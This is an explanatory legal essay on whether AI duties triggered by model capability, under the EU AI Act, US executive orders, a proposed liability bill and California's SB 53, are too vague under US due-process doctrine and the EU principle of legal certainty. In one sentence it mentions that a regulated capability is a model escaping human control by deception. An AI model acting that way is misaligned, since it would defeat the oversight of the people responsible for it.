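# Vagueness and Legal Certainty Objections to AI Duties Triggered by Capability

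## What capability-triggered duties are, and what the law means by vagueness

A capability-triggered duty is a legal obligation that applies to an AI developer because of what its model can do, regardless of the resources used to build it. Lawmakers use such duties because they worry about the abilities themselves, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Critics object that the wording of these laws, such as "high-impact capabilities" or "high levels of performance", leaves a firm unable to tell in advance whether the law covers it. American lawyers raise this objection under the doctrines of void for vagueness and fair notice, while European lawyers raise it under the principle of legal certainty.

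Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose model, the kind that powers chatbots and can attempt a very wide range of tasks. The company's records show that training took 8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. When its engineers tested the model, it wrote good software and found a fair number of security flaws in other people's software. Before release, the company's lawyers must determine whether any AI law covers the model. If a law uses a compute threshold, a trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, they only need to compare two numbers. If a law instead applies based on how capable the model is, they need the engineers' results and some indication in the law of which results would matter.

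The objection to capability-triggered duties concerns uncertainty about whether the law covers a company, a question that comes before what the company must do. Uncertainty about what the law requires is familiar from most business regulation. A firm told to test its product "reasonably" at least knows that somebody will judge its testing, and it can do more testing to be safe, but a firm that cannot tell whether the law covers it does not know whether to start. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to determine what falls in the category. When coverage is unclear, some firms will spend money on compliance they do not owe, others will break the law without meaning to, and the public will pay for the extra litigation.

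### Four definitions that use capability, and one that does not

Of the four main examples, only the European one is binding today. The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other obligations but kept the original timetable for those on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

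The oldest of the four texts is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. The fourth text, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is a proposed liability statute that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered to state legislators as a template in July 2026.

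| Text | Words that decide coverage | What a developer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" | A stated degree |
| *Article 3*, point 64, EU AI Act (in force) | capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" | A fixed standard, because the line is a comparison with other models |
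| Future of Life Institute bill (proposal) | "capabilities sufficient such that" the model could do grave harm if it ran "without meaningful human control" | A stated test |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" | A published line |

Parts of Biden's definition were clear. A "dual-use foundation model" had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a developer can count those. It was less clear what counted as a "high" level of performance. The order gave three examples of relevant tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A developer can learn from these what kind of task to worry about, but not how well the model must do at it, and the examples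 add more words of degree ("substantially", "powerful"). The definition also covered a model that someone could "easily" modify to reach the same level, which leaves unclear how much work counts as easy.

Biden's order set a temporary test for its reporting duties. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. While that test applied, the phrase "high levels of performance" did not itself decide who had to report. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the definition that uses this phrase as a matter of subjective evaluation and the temporary test as objective criteria that a laboratory could consult.

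The European phrase matters more. Under the amended Article 51, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, and the Commission can also designate a model by decision. The company with 8 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption, but its model could still meet the definition, so its lawyers have to ask how the model compares with the most advanced ones.

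The definition leaves open which models to compare against and on what measure. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a method that combines scores on several public tests and compares the total with that of a reference model. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as an illustration and leaves the actual choice of reference model to the enforcing authority. If the authority chose GPT-4o, a rather ordinary model of 2026 would count as having high-impact capabilities, but very few models would if it chose the strongest one now on sale. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Samuel Carey, 2025), a legal study of the Act's systemic-risk rules, calls the definition recursive because whether capabilities are high depends on how high capabilities already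 are.

The liability bill would treat developers of "frontier AI models" as manufacturers under state product liability law. A frontier model must handle tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning. It must also be able, if it ran without meaningful human control, to kill or injure people, cause "severe psychological harm" or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not specify a benchmark for this ability, who should evaluate it, or how likely the harm must be. The definition depends on what the model could do in conditions under which the developer may never have run it.

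The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a threshold of 10^26 operations as one way in which a company becomes a "frontier AI developer", with the number in square brackets for each legislature to settle. The threshold gives companies less certainty than it seems to, because liability attaches to frontier *models*, which only the capability clause defines. Courts would usually apply that definition after somebody had suffered harm, when the harm itself is good evidence that the model was capable of causing it, but a company deciding whether to release a model has no such evidence.

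Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmarking process. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance, so it contains a capability trigger without a duty, but where the line falls still matters to developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in a client memorandum, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, that the order contemplates no penalties for staying out, but they warn that firms that stay out may be worse placed for government contracts. They add that the scheme could become the foundation for more substantial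 federal oversight.

California instead uses a threshold based on training compute. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, explains that the state's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and keeps its strictest rules for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. New York and Illinois have adopted matching definitions. The company in the example used 8 percent of California's threshold, so its lawyers can conclude that its model is not covered, unless there is some dispute about which operations count.

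A compute threshold can miss a very capable model. Developers can get much of a large model's ability into a small one by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. This is one reason the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to commission a definition based on capability instead. California's legislators had tried something similar. In May 2024, the state Senate passed a version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also covered models trained with enough compute to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, later amendments replaced that clause with a minimum of $100 million in training costs, and Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill.

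### Vagueness and its neighbours

In ordinary speech, all four capability definitions are vague. Philosophers and linguists use the word more narrowly, which helps here because it separates problems that need different solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002), they broadly agree that borderline cases are what make a term vague. In a borderline case, the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the facts are known. The philosopher David Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, takes the last condition from Paul Grice: the speaker does not know whether to apply the word, and this "is not due to ignorance of the facts".

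Suppose the company's engineers test the model until they have nothing left to find out. They know that it breaks into a third of the practice networks unaided and another third with hints from an expert, and they know what each attempt costs. Two well-informed people could still disagree about whether the model shows "high levels of performance", and no further experiment would show either of them to be wrong.

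The ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites, shows why better measurement does not help. Suppose a model can work on its own for ten hours at breaking into a network, and that this is a high level of performance. A model that can work for one minute less surely performs at a high level too. The same reasoning applies to the next minute and the one after it, and after 599 steps it implies that a model that can work alone for only one minute is also highly capable, which nobody would accept. A regulator can avoid this result by decreeing that eight hours is enough. That rule is clear, but the regulator has no good answer if a developer asks why the line is not at seven hours and fifty-nine minutes.

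Real capability terms are vague in more ways than "heap" because they depend on more than minutes of unaided work. Success rate, cost and the range of targets also matter, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another. Lanius observes that most legal expressions have many such dimensions, and that nothing determines which one prevails in a given case.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous text has two or more distinct readings, and the problem is solved once somebody with authority picks one. For example, an annex to the AI Act lists criteria for designating a model, including its number of parameters and registered users. Carey points out that the Act leaves it unclear whether an assessor must consider every criterion or may choose among them. A one-line amendment would fix that, whereas the vagueness of "high" can be removed only by replacing the word.

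People also confuse vagueness with generality, which is breadth of application. Lanius treats the two as independent and gives "person" as an example of a general word, since it covers children and millionaires alike. SB 53's definition is precise but general, because it covers any foundation model above the threshold, whatever its purpose. The liability bill's reference to severe psychological harm may be a problem of breadth more than vagueness. If chatbots with quite modest capabilities can cause such harm, the clause covers them fairly clearly, and their makers' objection is that it covers too much.

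The last kind of uncertainty is ignorance. Before the engineers ran their tests, the company did not know whether its model could break into a network, but testing could settle the question. Following the philosopher Roy Sorensen, Lanius calls an unclear case "relative" if some means of inquiry would settle it and "absolute" if none would. Only absolute borderline cases make a term vague. By that standard the June 2026 order may not be vague, because the National Security Agency's threshold could be an exact score on a particular test. Developers don't know the threshold because the government keeps it secret. The European definition raises both problems. A company may not know what its rivals' models can do, which is ignorance. It also may not know what it takes to "match" them when its own model is better at code and worse at biology, which is vagueness. Much of the uncertainty in the liability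 bill is also ignorance, about how a model would behave without supervision, but "severe" and "meaningful" would remain vague after any amount of testing.

Nearly every word in a statute is vague in the philosopher's sense, so a legal rule against all vagueness would invalidate every statute. Lanius argues that lawmakers can instead hope to reduce the number of *actual* borderline cases, meaning those that arise. For capability triggers, that number depends on the market as well as the drafting. The phrase "the most advanced" is clear enough in practice when three models are far ahead of the rest, but it produces many doubtful cases when thirty are bunched near the top.

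Lanius also argues that vagueness is useful because it spares legislators from deciding everything in advance and leaves hard cases to judges and officials, who have more information when those cases arise. Leaving hard cases to them is somewhat suspect under American vagueness doctrine.

### The three legal tests

The US Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and judges derive the void-for-vagueness doctrine from that guarantee. Under the doctrine, a law is invalid if it fails to give people of ordinary intelligence fair warning of what it requires, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. For example, an official might pursue one developer and spare another with a very similar model. Judges demand the most precision from criminal laws and laws that restrict speech, and less from economic regulation. They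 are also more lenient when a law has a scienter requirement, which means it punishes only people who knew, or were reckless about, the facts that made their conduct unlawful. A challenger can attack the law as a whole (a facial challenge) or its use in their own case (an as-applied challenge).

A fair notice objection rests on the same guarantee but usually challenges a particular penalty rather than the whole statute. A party must be able to learn what the law requires before the government penalises it, whether from the text of the rule, official guidance, earlier decisions or a direct warning. This requirement matters most where an agency enforces a broad statute. The statute may be clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge even though no developer could have predicted the agency's reading of it. In that case, the developer escapes the fine but the statute remains in force. The dispute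 also makes the agency's reading known to everyone, so the agency may be able to enforce that reading from then on.

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, so it binds EU institutions when they legislate and member states when they apply EU law, even when a particular text does not mention it. It requires rules to be clear, precise and foreseeable in effect, so that people can know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. The requirement is strictest for rules that impose burdens or penalties. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits criminal punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. A company can invoke legal certainty to ask the EU courts to hold a rule invalid, or only to challenge a decision that applies the rule to the company. The principle therefore covers much of what American lawyers divide between vagueness and fair notice.

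## The US objection: capability definitions give no fair warning

Critics of capability definitions have to argue from older Supreme Court cases, because the American definitions are revoked, voluntary or only proposed, and courts have had no occasion to rule on them. Critics use these older cases, which concern wages, loitering and gun crime, to support both complaints in the vagueness doctrine, lack of fair warning and arbitrary enforcement. Some of the cases also depend on comparisons with others and on hypothetical risks, the two things that make capability definitions hard to apply.

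### Innocent firms and unguided officials

The objection usually starts from *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons why vague laws are a problem. First, people need a reasonable chance to know what is unlawful so that they can avoid it. Second, a law without explicit standards leaves basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who make them case by case and may treat similar people differently. Third, when a vague law touches on free speech, people who cannot see the boundary "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to.

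A developer unsure what "high levels of performance" means may likewise be overcautious, for example by withholding a model that the law does not cover.

The complaint about officials comes mainly from *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). Police in California detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years under a loitering law, although prosecutors charged him only twice. The law required anyone police stopped on suspicion to produce "credible and reliable" identification. California's lawyers conceded that a person broke the law unless the officer was satisfied with the identification. One officer might accept the name and address of a jogger without papers, while another might question him about his route. The Court held the law void on its face and wrote that the legislature's duty to set minimal guidelines for enforcement was a more important part of the vagueness doctrine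 than actual notice.

Under a statute about "high levels of performance", a state attorney general could investigate a company that has criticised the governor and leave alone a rival whose model has nearly identical test results. A judge would find nothing in the statute to show that this was wrong, since an official could sincerely call either model's performance high or not high. A large AI company can hire lawyers and consult the regulator, which weakens its claim that it had no notice but does not protect it from selective enforcement.

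*Kolender* has limits as a precedent for AI companies. The loitering law carried criminal penalties and affected freedom of movement, and the Court noted in a footnote that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test. It also said that due process does not require "impossible standards" of clarity, but that more precise wording was possible and practical in Lawson's case. A critic would say that capability definitions could also be more precise, because a legislature could name a test and a score. The objection depends partly on whether such a test would remain useful for at least a year, which is a factual question.

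### A wage that depended on other people's wages

*Connally v. General Construction Co* (1926) is close to the AI problem, although it concerned wages. An Oklahoma law required contractors working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the job. A contractor who paid less faced a fine or three to six months in prison, and each day counted as a separate offence. General Construction was building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, and paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner said the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute.

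Oklahoma argued that the current wage was a fact that anyone could discover by investigating. The commissioner had investigated, and his survey of local employers found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05. The company's own 25 labourers earned between $3.20 and $6.50. The statute was written as if there were one current rate, but employers paid many different rates. The Court found no reason to think the legislature meant the lowest, the highest or the average, and said that any of these readings was as likely to defeat the law's purpose as to promote it.

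The word "locality" added a second uncertainty. Two men walking away from the bridge would probably disagree about where its locality ended, and the state court's interpretation, "neighborhood", was just as vague. The Court called the result a "double uncertainty" and held the law invalid as a criminal statute. The relevant facts were known by then, so the problem was vagueness in the philosopher's sense. A better survey would have found more wages without settling which one applied.

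If Congress borrowed the European wording and regulated models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a developer could make nearly the same argument as the bridge builder. If a regulator tested five leading models on breaking into practice networks and found success rates of 52, 58, 61, 70 and 83 percent, a model that succeeded 60 percent of the time would match or exceed two of them but not the other three. It would also be unclear whether the model at 52 percent counts as one of the "most advanced", just as it was unclear how far the locality extended. The developer could also object that a model can be ahead on software and behind on biology, a problem the bridge builder did not have because a wage is a single number.

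However, a definition that relies on comparison with others is not necessarily too vague. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) likens relative definitions of frontier AI to the approval of generic drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration compares with drugs already on the market. A generic manufacturer knows which approved drug it is copying, whereas Oklahoma's contractors had no such reference point. A statute could give AI developers one by naming a particular model.

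The Court in *Connally* also listed why courts had upheld other imprecise laws. Some used technical terms that people in the trade knew well, some used words with a long-settled common-law meaning, and some supplied "a standard of some sort" through their text or subject. Capability terms currently fit these categories poorly. Engineers share a vocabulary for individual tests, but they have not agreed on the point at which a score becomes "high". That could change if the industry settled on a threshold.

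Justices Holmes and Brandeis would have decided the case more narrowly. They agreed that the company should win, but only because it was not breaking the law by any criterion available near Cleveland. On their approach, a developer could escape punishment if it was doubtful whether the statute covered its model, while the statute stayed in force for models it plainly covered.

### From an imagined burglary to an imagined attack

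The most ambitious version of the objection relies on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Under federal law, a felon who possessed a gun normally faced up to 10 years in prison. If he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", the sentence became 15 years to life. The definition listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added any other crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to somebody else. Lawyers call this last part the residual clause. Samuel Johnson had a conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the government argued that this was a violent felony.

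Writing for the Court, Justice Scalia explained that earlier cases prevented a judge from looking at what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. The judge instead had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and imagine how it would play out. For attempted burglary, the Court had once pictured a guard or a homeowner confronting an armed burglar, while dissenting Justices had pictured somebody shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. The statute gave judges no way to choose between these accounts.

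After choosing one, the judge had to decide whether its risk was "serious" by comparing it with four listed crimes that vary greatly in danger. Scalia wrote that each uncertainty might be tolerable in isolation, but the clause failed because a judge had to estimate an unknown risk and then compare it with a standard that was also unknown.

Capability definitions can combine two uncertainties in a similar way. What a model can do depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, software and further training that testers use to draw out its abilities. In the earlier example, the company's model broke into twice as many practice networks with an expert's hints as without them. Better software or further training on break-ins might raise both figures. A statute that refers to "high levels of performance" without specifying the elicitation leaves the company unsure which figure counts and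 whether that figure is high. The clause in Biden's order about "easily" modified models added another uncertainty.

Another part of *Johnson* helps the critics. The government had argued that the clause must have some clear meaning because some crimes were obviously risky. The Court replied that it had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unjust. By the same reasoning, a legislature could not save a capability definition by pointing to one clear case, such as a model that could design a pathogen from start to finish.

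The Court was also struck that lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to investigate, and not only about close cases, which arise even under clear laws. In conspiracy cases, for example, some judges considered only the danger of the agreement itself, while others asked how likely the conspirators were to carry it out. AI evaluators could easily divide in the same way, if one tested the model as the company sells it and another tested what a determined expert could make it do.

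The parallel is weak in one important respect, because people can test an actual model but nobody could test the ordinary case of attempted burglary. Scalia wrote that the Court did not generally doubt laws that apply "a qualitative standard such as 'substantial risk' to real-world conduct", and he noted that criminal law is full of them. Little uses the title of a SCOTUSblog commentary on the decision, *But is the real problem the “categorical” approach?*, to ask whether the fault lay in the rule that made judges ignore the defendant's actual conduct. If so, *Johnson* has little bearing on a statute under which officials examine a particular model.

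Critics can rightly reply that a test result is less simple than it looks, because it varies with the testers' effort and skill. But the company can still run the model under each set-up and record the results. Its difficulty is choosing among several real measurements when the law does not say which one matters. This is much closer to the Oklahoma wage survey than to the imagined burglary, and the Oklahoma law was also invalid. Critics therefore have a better argument if they rely on the facts of *Connally* and cite *Johnson* only for the proposition that uncertainties which are tolerable separately may be too much together.

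The comparison with *Johnson* fits the Future of Life Institute's liability bill better, because the bill depends on what a model could do if it ran "without meaningful human control". A company can test this in a sealed environment. But deciding whether the model could seriously disrupt a power grid also requires imagining whether the grid's engineers would notice and how fast they would respond, and two experts may give accounts as different as the two about the burglar. A court hearing a claim under the bill would at least start from a real injury.

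The timing of a challenge also matters. The Court had already decided four cases about the residual clause, using a different test nearly every time, and it treated this record as proof that nobody could make the clause workable. A company that challenged a new AI statute in its first month would have no such record to cite, so it would have to persuade the judge that regulators and courts were going to fail to make the statute workable.

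The reasoning in *Johnson* also suggests a fairly easy fix. If the uncertainties make a law void only in combination, a legislature that specified how to elicit a model's capabilities might be able to keep the word "high". That is not guaranteed, since the Court struck down the grocery law over a single vague phrase, but that was a criminal law. For a federal statute, a court could make the fix itself by reading "capability" to mean, for example, what the model can do with tools that ordinary customers have. Federal judges have less freedom with state laws. The Court said in *Grayned* that they have no power to narrow those laws and must work from the text and from how state courts have read it or similar laws.

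### Whether fines on companies deserve the strict test

Nearly all of these precedents concerned prison, while an AI company that misjudges a capability threshold is more likely to face a fine. Regulators would therefore argue for a weaker test. The government made this argument in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a deportation case. Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, had two burglary convictions, and immigration judges held that burglary was a "crime of violence" under a definition much like the one in *Johnson*. The government said that because deportation is civil, the Court should strike the definition down only if it was "unintelligible".

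Five Justices held the definition void, but they disagreed about why the strict test applied. Justice Kagan and three others relied on the gravity of deportation, which earlier cases had compared to banishment. Justice Gorsuch, writing alone, rejected a weaker test for civil laws in general. He pointed out that civil penalties now include confiscatory fines and the loss of professional licences and homes, some of them harsher than the punishment for felonies. He saw no reason why Congress should have to speak more clearly to deport someone than to take away the business licence that supports a family.

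If a majority adopted Gorsuch's view, an AI company facing a very large fine could demand the same clarity as a criminal defendant, and the government would lose its easiest answer to a vagueness claim. The reasoning of the other Justices in the majority helps a company much less, because a fine is not as severe as exile. The Court has also repeatedly said that it tolerates more imprecision when penalties are civil, most prominently in *Hoffman Estates* (1982), and Gorsuch acknowledged those statements. Justice Thomas offers companies a little more support, even though he doubts that the vagueness doctrine has any basis in the Constitution. He wrote in a footnote in *Johnson* that "penal" laws include those that impose fines through civil process as punishment for breaking regulations.

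Gorsuch also grounded the doctrine in the separation of powers. Elected legislators are supposed to make the rules in public, and a vague statute lets them pass that job to prosecutors and judges. Critics can make this argument against a legislature that writes "high-impact" and leaves officials to decide what it means. The related rule against delegating legislative power is currently a weak obstacle. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe its "intelligible principle" requirement as lenient in practice, though they add that some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it.

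Gorsuch wrote that Congress could remedy the vagueness by keeping its list of specific crimes or by deporting people for any felony that carries a prison sentence of a specified length. The length of a sentence is only a rough guide to how violent a crime is, but anyone can look it up. Supporters of compute thresholds make the same trade-off when they count arithmetic operations instead of judging what a model can do.

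### What agencies had failed to make clear

Congress usually writes a broad definition, and an agency fills it in with regulations. Van Arsdale and Frazier say these regulations should be "sufficiently concrete to give notice". Fair notice cases arise when the agency punishes somebody before it has issued regulations that are concrete enough.

The best-known case involves PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. General Electric drained them from old transformers and rinsed the transformers with solvent. It then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse some of it, and burned the contaminated remainder. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules as requiring the company to burn the whole mixture at once. ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that the federal appeals court in Washington thought this reading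 reasonable. But the agency had not made clear that the rules prohibited distillation before burning. Judge Tatel wrote that the company had no fair warning, and the court cancelled the $25,000 fine.

The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the EPA's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the agency's rules and public statements. The EPA's own offices had disagreed about what the rules meant, which counted against the agency. The same court had reached a similar result four years earlier, when it upheld the agency's interpretation of a PCB rule but set aside a waste company's penalty because the rule was inherently uncertain, according to ELR's *Rollins Envtl. Servs. (NJ) v. EPA* (1991).

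An AI regulator could face the same difficulty with elicitation. Suppose it fines a developer whose model reached a dangerous level only after outsiders trained it further. A court might agree that "capability" can include what a model does after such training, and still cancel the fine because no published guidance had said so. The ruling would warn later developers, but testers keep inventing new ways to draw out a model's abilities, and each could raise a question that no guidance had settled. To keep its fines from being overturned, a regulator has to publish its interpretation before enforcing it, and keep doing so as new methods appear.

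In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against Fox and ABC because the broadcasters had no notice, at the time of the broadcasts, that brief swearing or nudity could break the rules. The Federal Communications Commission's earlier guidance had suggested that a single passing expletive was not indecent. In 2004 the Commission announced that one could be. It then applied the new policy to swearing at award shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003, and to about seven seconds of nudity in an ABC police drama, for which it fined ABC stations roughly $1.24 million. The Commission had not fined Fox, but the Court said the finding alone could harm Fox's reputation and count against it when its licences came up for renewal. A developer could make a similar complaint if a regulator lowered its threshold and applied the new one to a model already on sale, even if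 the only result was an official finding that the model had been dangerous.

*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) is a less direct precedent, though critics of vague technology regulation often use it. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal information of about 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to set up a "reasonable" data-security programme. The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD must do or stop doing, so a judge enforcing it could not have told whether the company had obeyed. The decision concerns what an order must contain, and the court did not hold the underlying statute vague. It would therefore help an AI company ordered to make its model "reasonably safe" more than one unsure whether the law applied to it.

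These doctrines can affect a regulator even when nobody goes to court. In *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity*, Mintz (2016) complains that courts had rejected too many of the EPA's new regulations for lack of fair notice. He adds that ambiguous rules can weaken the agency's position in settlement talks, because the company's lawyers know that a court might overturn a fine.

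### Why developers add speech claims

The Supreme Court said in *Fox* that laws affecting speech require "rigorous adherence" to the notice requirements. A speech claim can also make it easier to attack the whole statute, because the Court said in *Kolender* that it allows facial challenges to laws that reach a substantial amount of constitutionally protected conduct. An AI company that can show an effect on speech can therefore avoid the leniency that courts usually show to business regulation. This is why xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed against a California law on disclosing training data, pleads compelled speech alongside vagueness.

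How much this helps against a capability-triggered duty depends on what the duty requires. A law that made developers of highly capable models publish safety reports would compel them to speak. A duty to guard a model against theft has much less to do with speech, whatever triggers it.

Limits on releasing a model are harder to classify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. They rely partly on the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to export an encryption program he wanted to publish and teach. A district court agreed that software could be speech. By their account, the appeals court then excluded object code, which machines run and people do not read, and the case left no binding precedent. If they are right about weights,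 a developer cannot count on the stricter test when the government blocks the release of its trained model.

A somewhat vague law can survive even when it restricts speech. The ordinance in *Grayned* prohibited wilful noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, and the protester had been demonstrating about race and the curriculum. The Court found the question close but upheld the ordinance, reasoning that people could measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity and that the city had to show the noise caused the disruption. A capability definition has no baseline as familiar as normal school activity unless the drafters or the regulator supply one.

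Mark and Scher consider due process concerns negligible for a system in which developers need approval before they release a model. On due process, they are mainly concerned with when a developer acquires a legal entitlement that the government must respect. An approval system reduces the risk of surprise because a company that applies gets an answer before it acts. But if only highly capable models need approval, the company must first work out whether it has to apply.

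## The US defence: courts accept imprecise standards for business

American companies already obey many laws that rely on imprecise words. Antitrust law forbids only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices. According to McCarl (2014), courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation, even when breaking the rule is a crime. Outside free speech cases, courts have used the vagueness doctrine mainly against vagrancy laws and similar offences.

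Defenders of capability definitions want courts to treat them the same way. They can argue that *Kolender* and *Johnson* concerned loitering and prison sentences, while a capability definition would apply to a few large companies selling a product. *Connally*, the Oklahoma wage case, is harder for them to distinguish because it involved a business. But contractors faced prison under the Oklahoma law, and the Court decided the case in 1926, when it struck down economic regulation far more readily than it does now.

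### A licence to sell pipes

Regulators would rely most on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). Hoffman Estates, a Chicago suburb, required shops to get a licence before selling any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licence cost $150, and shops had to record each buyer's name and address for the police. Violations carried a fine of $10 to $500 a day. The village concluded that Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, appeared to be breaking the ordinance. Flipside sued instead of applying for a licence.

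The Court concluded that Flipside had "ample warning" that it needed a licence, even though a pipe can hold tobacco as well as cannabis. Flipside could argue, as an AI developer might, that studying its own product did not tell it whether the law applied. But the Court read "designed" as referring to the features a manufacturer gives an item, and roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, plainly met that test. "Marketed" depended on the retailer's intent, and Flipside had displayed a magazine and books about illegal drugs near its pipes and coloured rolling papers.

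Flipside challenged the whole ordinance before the village had enforced it. The Court held that when a law does not restrict much constitutionally protected conduct, this kind of facial challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. It also dismissed the shop's fear of arbitrary enforcement as speculative. In theory, the village might prosecute somebody for selling a paper clip next to a copy of *Rolling Stone*, but the Court saw no constitutional problem unless the village did so.

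The opinion is also the main source of the factors, described earlier, that make judges stricter or more lenient about vagueness. Economic regulation can be less precise because it usually covers a narrow subject and businesses have good reason to read the law before they act. A scienter requirement can make up for some lack of notice, and a business can ask the regulator what a rule means. In *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that businesses are more likely than other people to know the legal limits and better able to clear up doubts by asking.

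Most of these factors would favour the government in a dispute over an AI capability definition. Even if a judge followed Justice Gorsuch in *Dimaya* and refused to apply a more lenient test to civil laws, the government could cite *Hoffman Estates*. The village in that case conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Court thought this might call for a relatively strict test but still held that the ordinance was clear enough.

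Being able to ask the regulator helps only if somebody has authority to answer. Under the Future of Life Institute's liability bill, a developer would have nobody to ask before release. Even where an agency exists, answering would take more work than it did for the village attorney, who could define "roach clips" and "pipes" in written guidelines and expect them to last for years. The agency would have to test the AI model, and the developer might need a new answer after further training.

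A scienter requirement also helps less with notice than the Court suggested. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that people can know all the relevant facts without knowing that the law covers them. The company in the earlier example knows that its model broke into a third of the practice networks unaided. A statute that punishes only "knowing" violations would therefore give it little protection if it is unsure whether a third counts as "high". The requirement would, however, protect a company that had tested carefully and still missed a dangerous ability.

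Legal scholars have criticised the factors more generally. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls them "blunt categorizations". A civil fine large enough to close an AI company gets the lenient treatment, while the village's $500 fine in *Hoffman Estates* might have called for a stricter test. But the categories do influence results. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against loitering by gang members, noting that it did not simply regulate business and had no scienter requirement. A capability definition without a scienter requirement would resemble the *Hoffman Estates* law in regulating business and the *Morales* ordinance in lacking scienter.

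### When the fact exists but is hard to prove

The defence's best answer to complaints about noisy and inconsistent test results comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008), which concerned a federal law against offering or requesting child pornography. The law applied to anyone who made the offer in a way that reflected a belief that the material was child pornography, or who intended to make someone else believe it was. A federal appeals court had held these words too vague. It imagined three people sending the same innocent photograph of sleeping toddlers, including a proud grandparent and an abuser hoping to trade images, and thought prosecutors could arguably charge all three.

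Justice Scalia, who later wrote *Johnson*, wrote the opinion reversing that decision. He said that people can imagine close cases under virtually any statute, and that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt deals with them. A law is vague when guilt depends on some fact and the law leaves unclear "precisely what that fact is." The Court had struck down laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct because neither the statutes nor settled legal usage defined those words. A claim that a person held a belief, by contrast, is either true or false, even when it is hard to prove.

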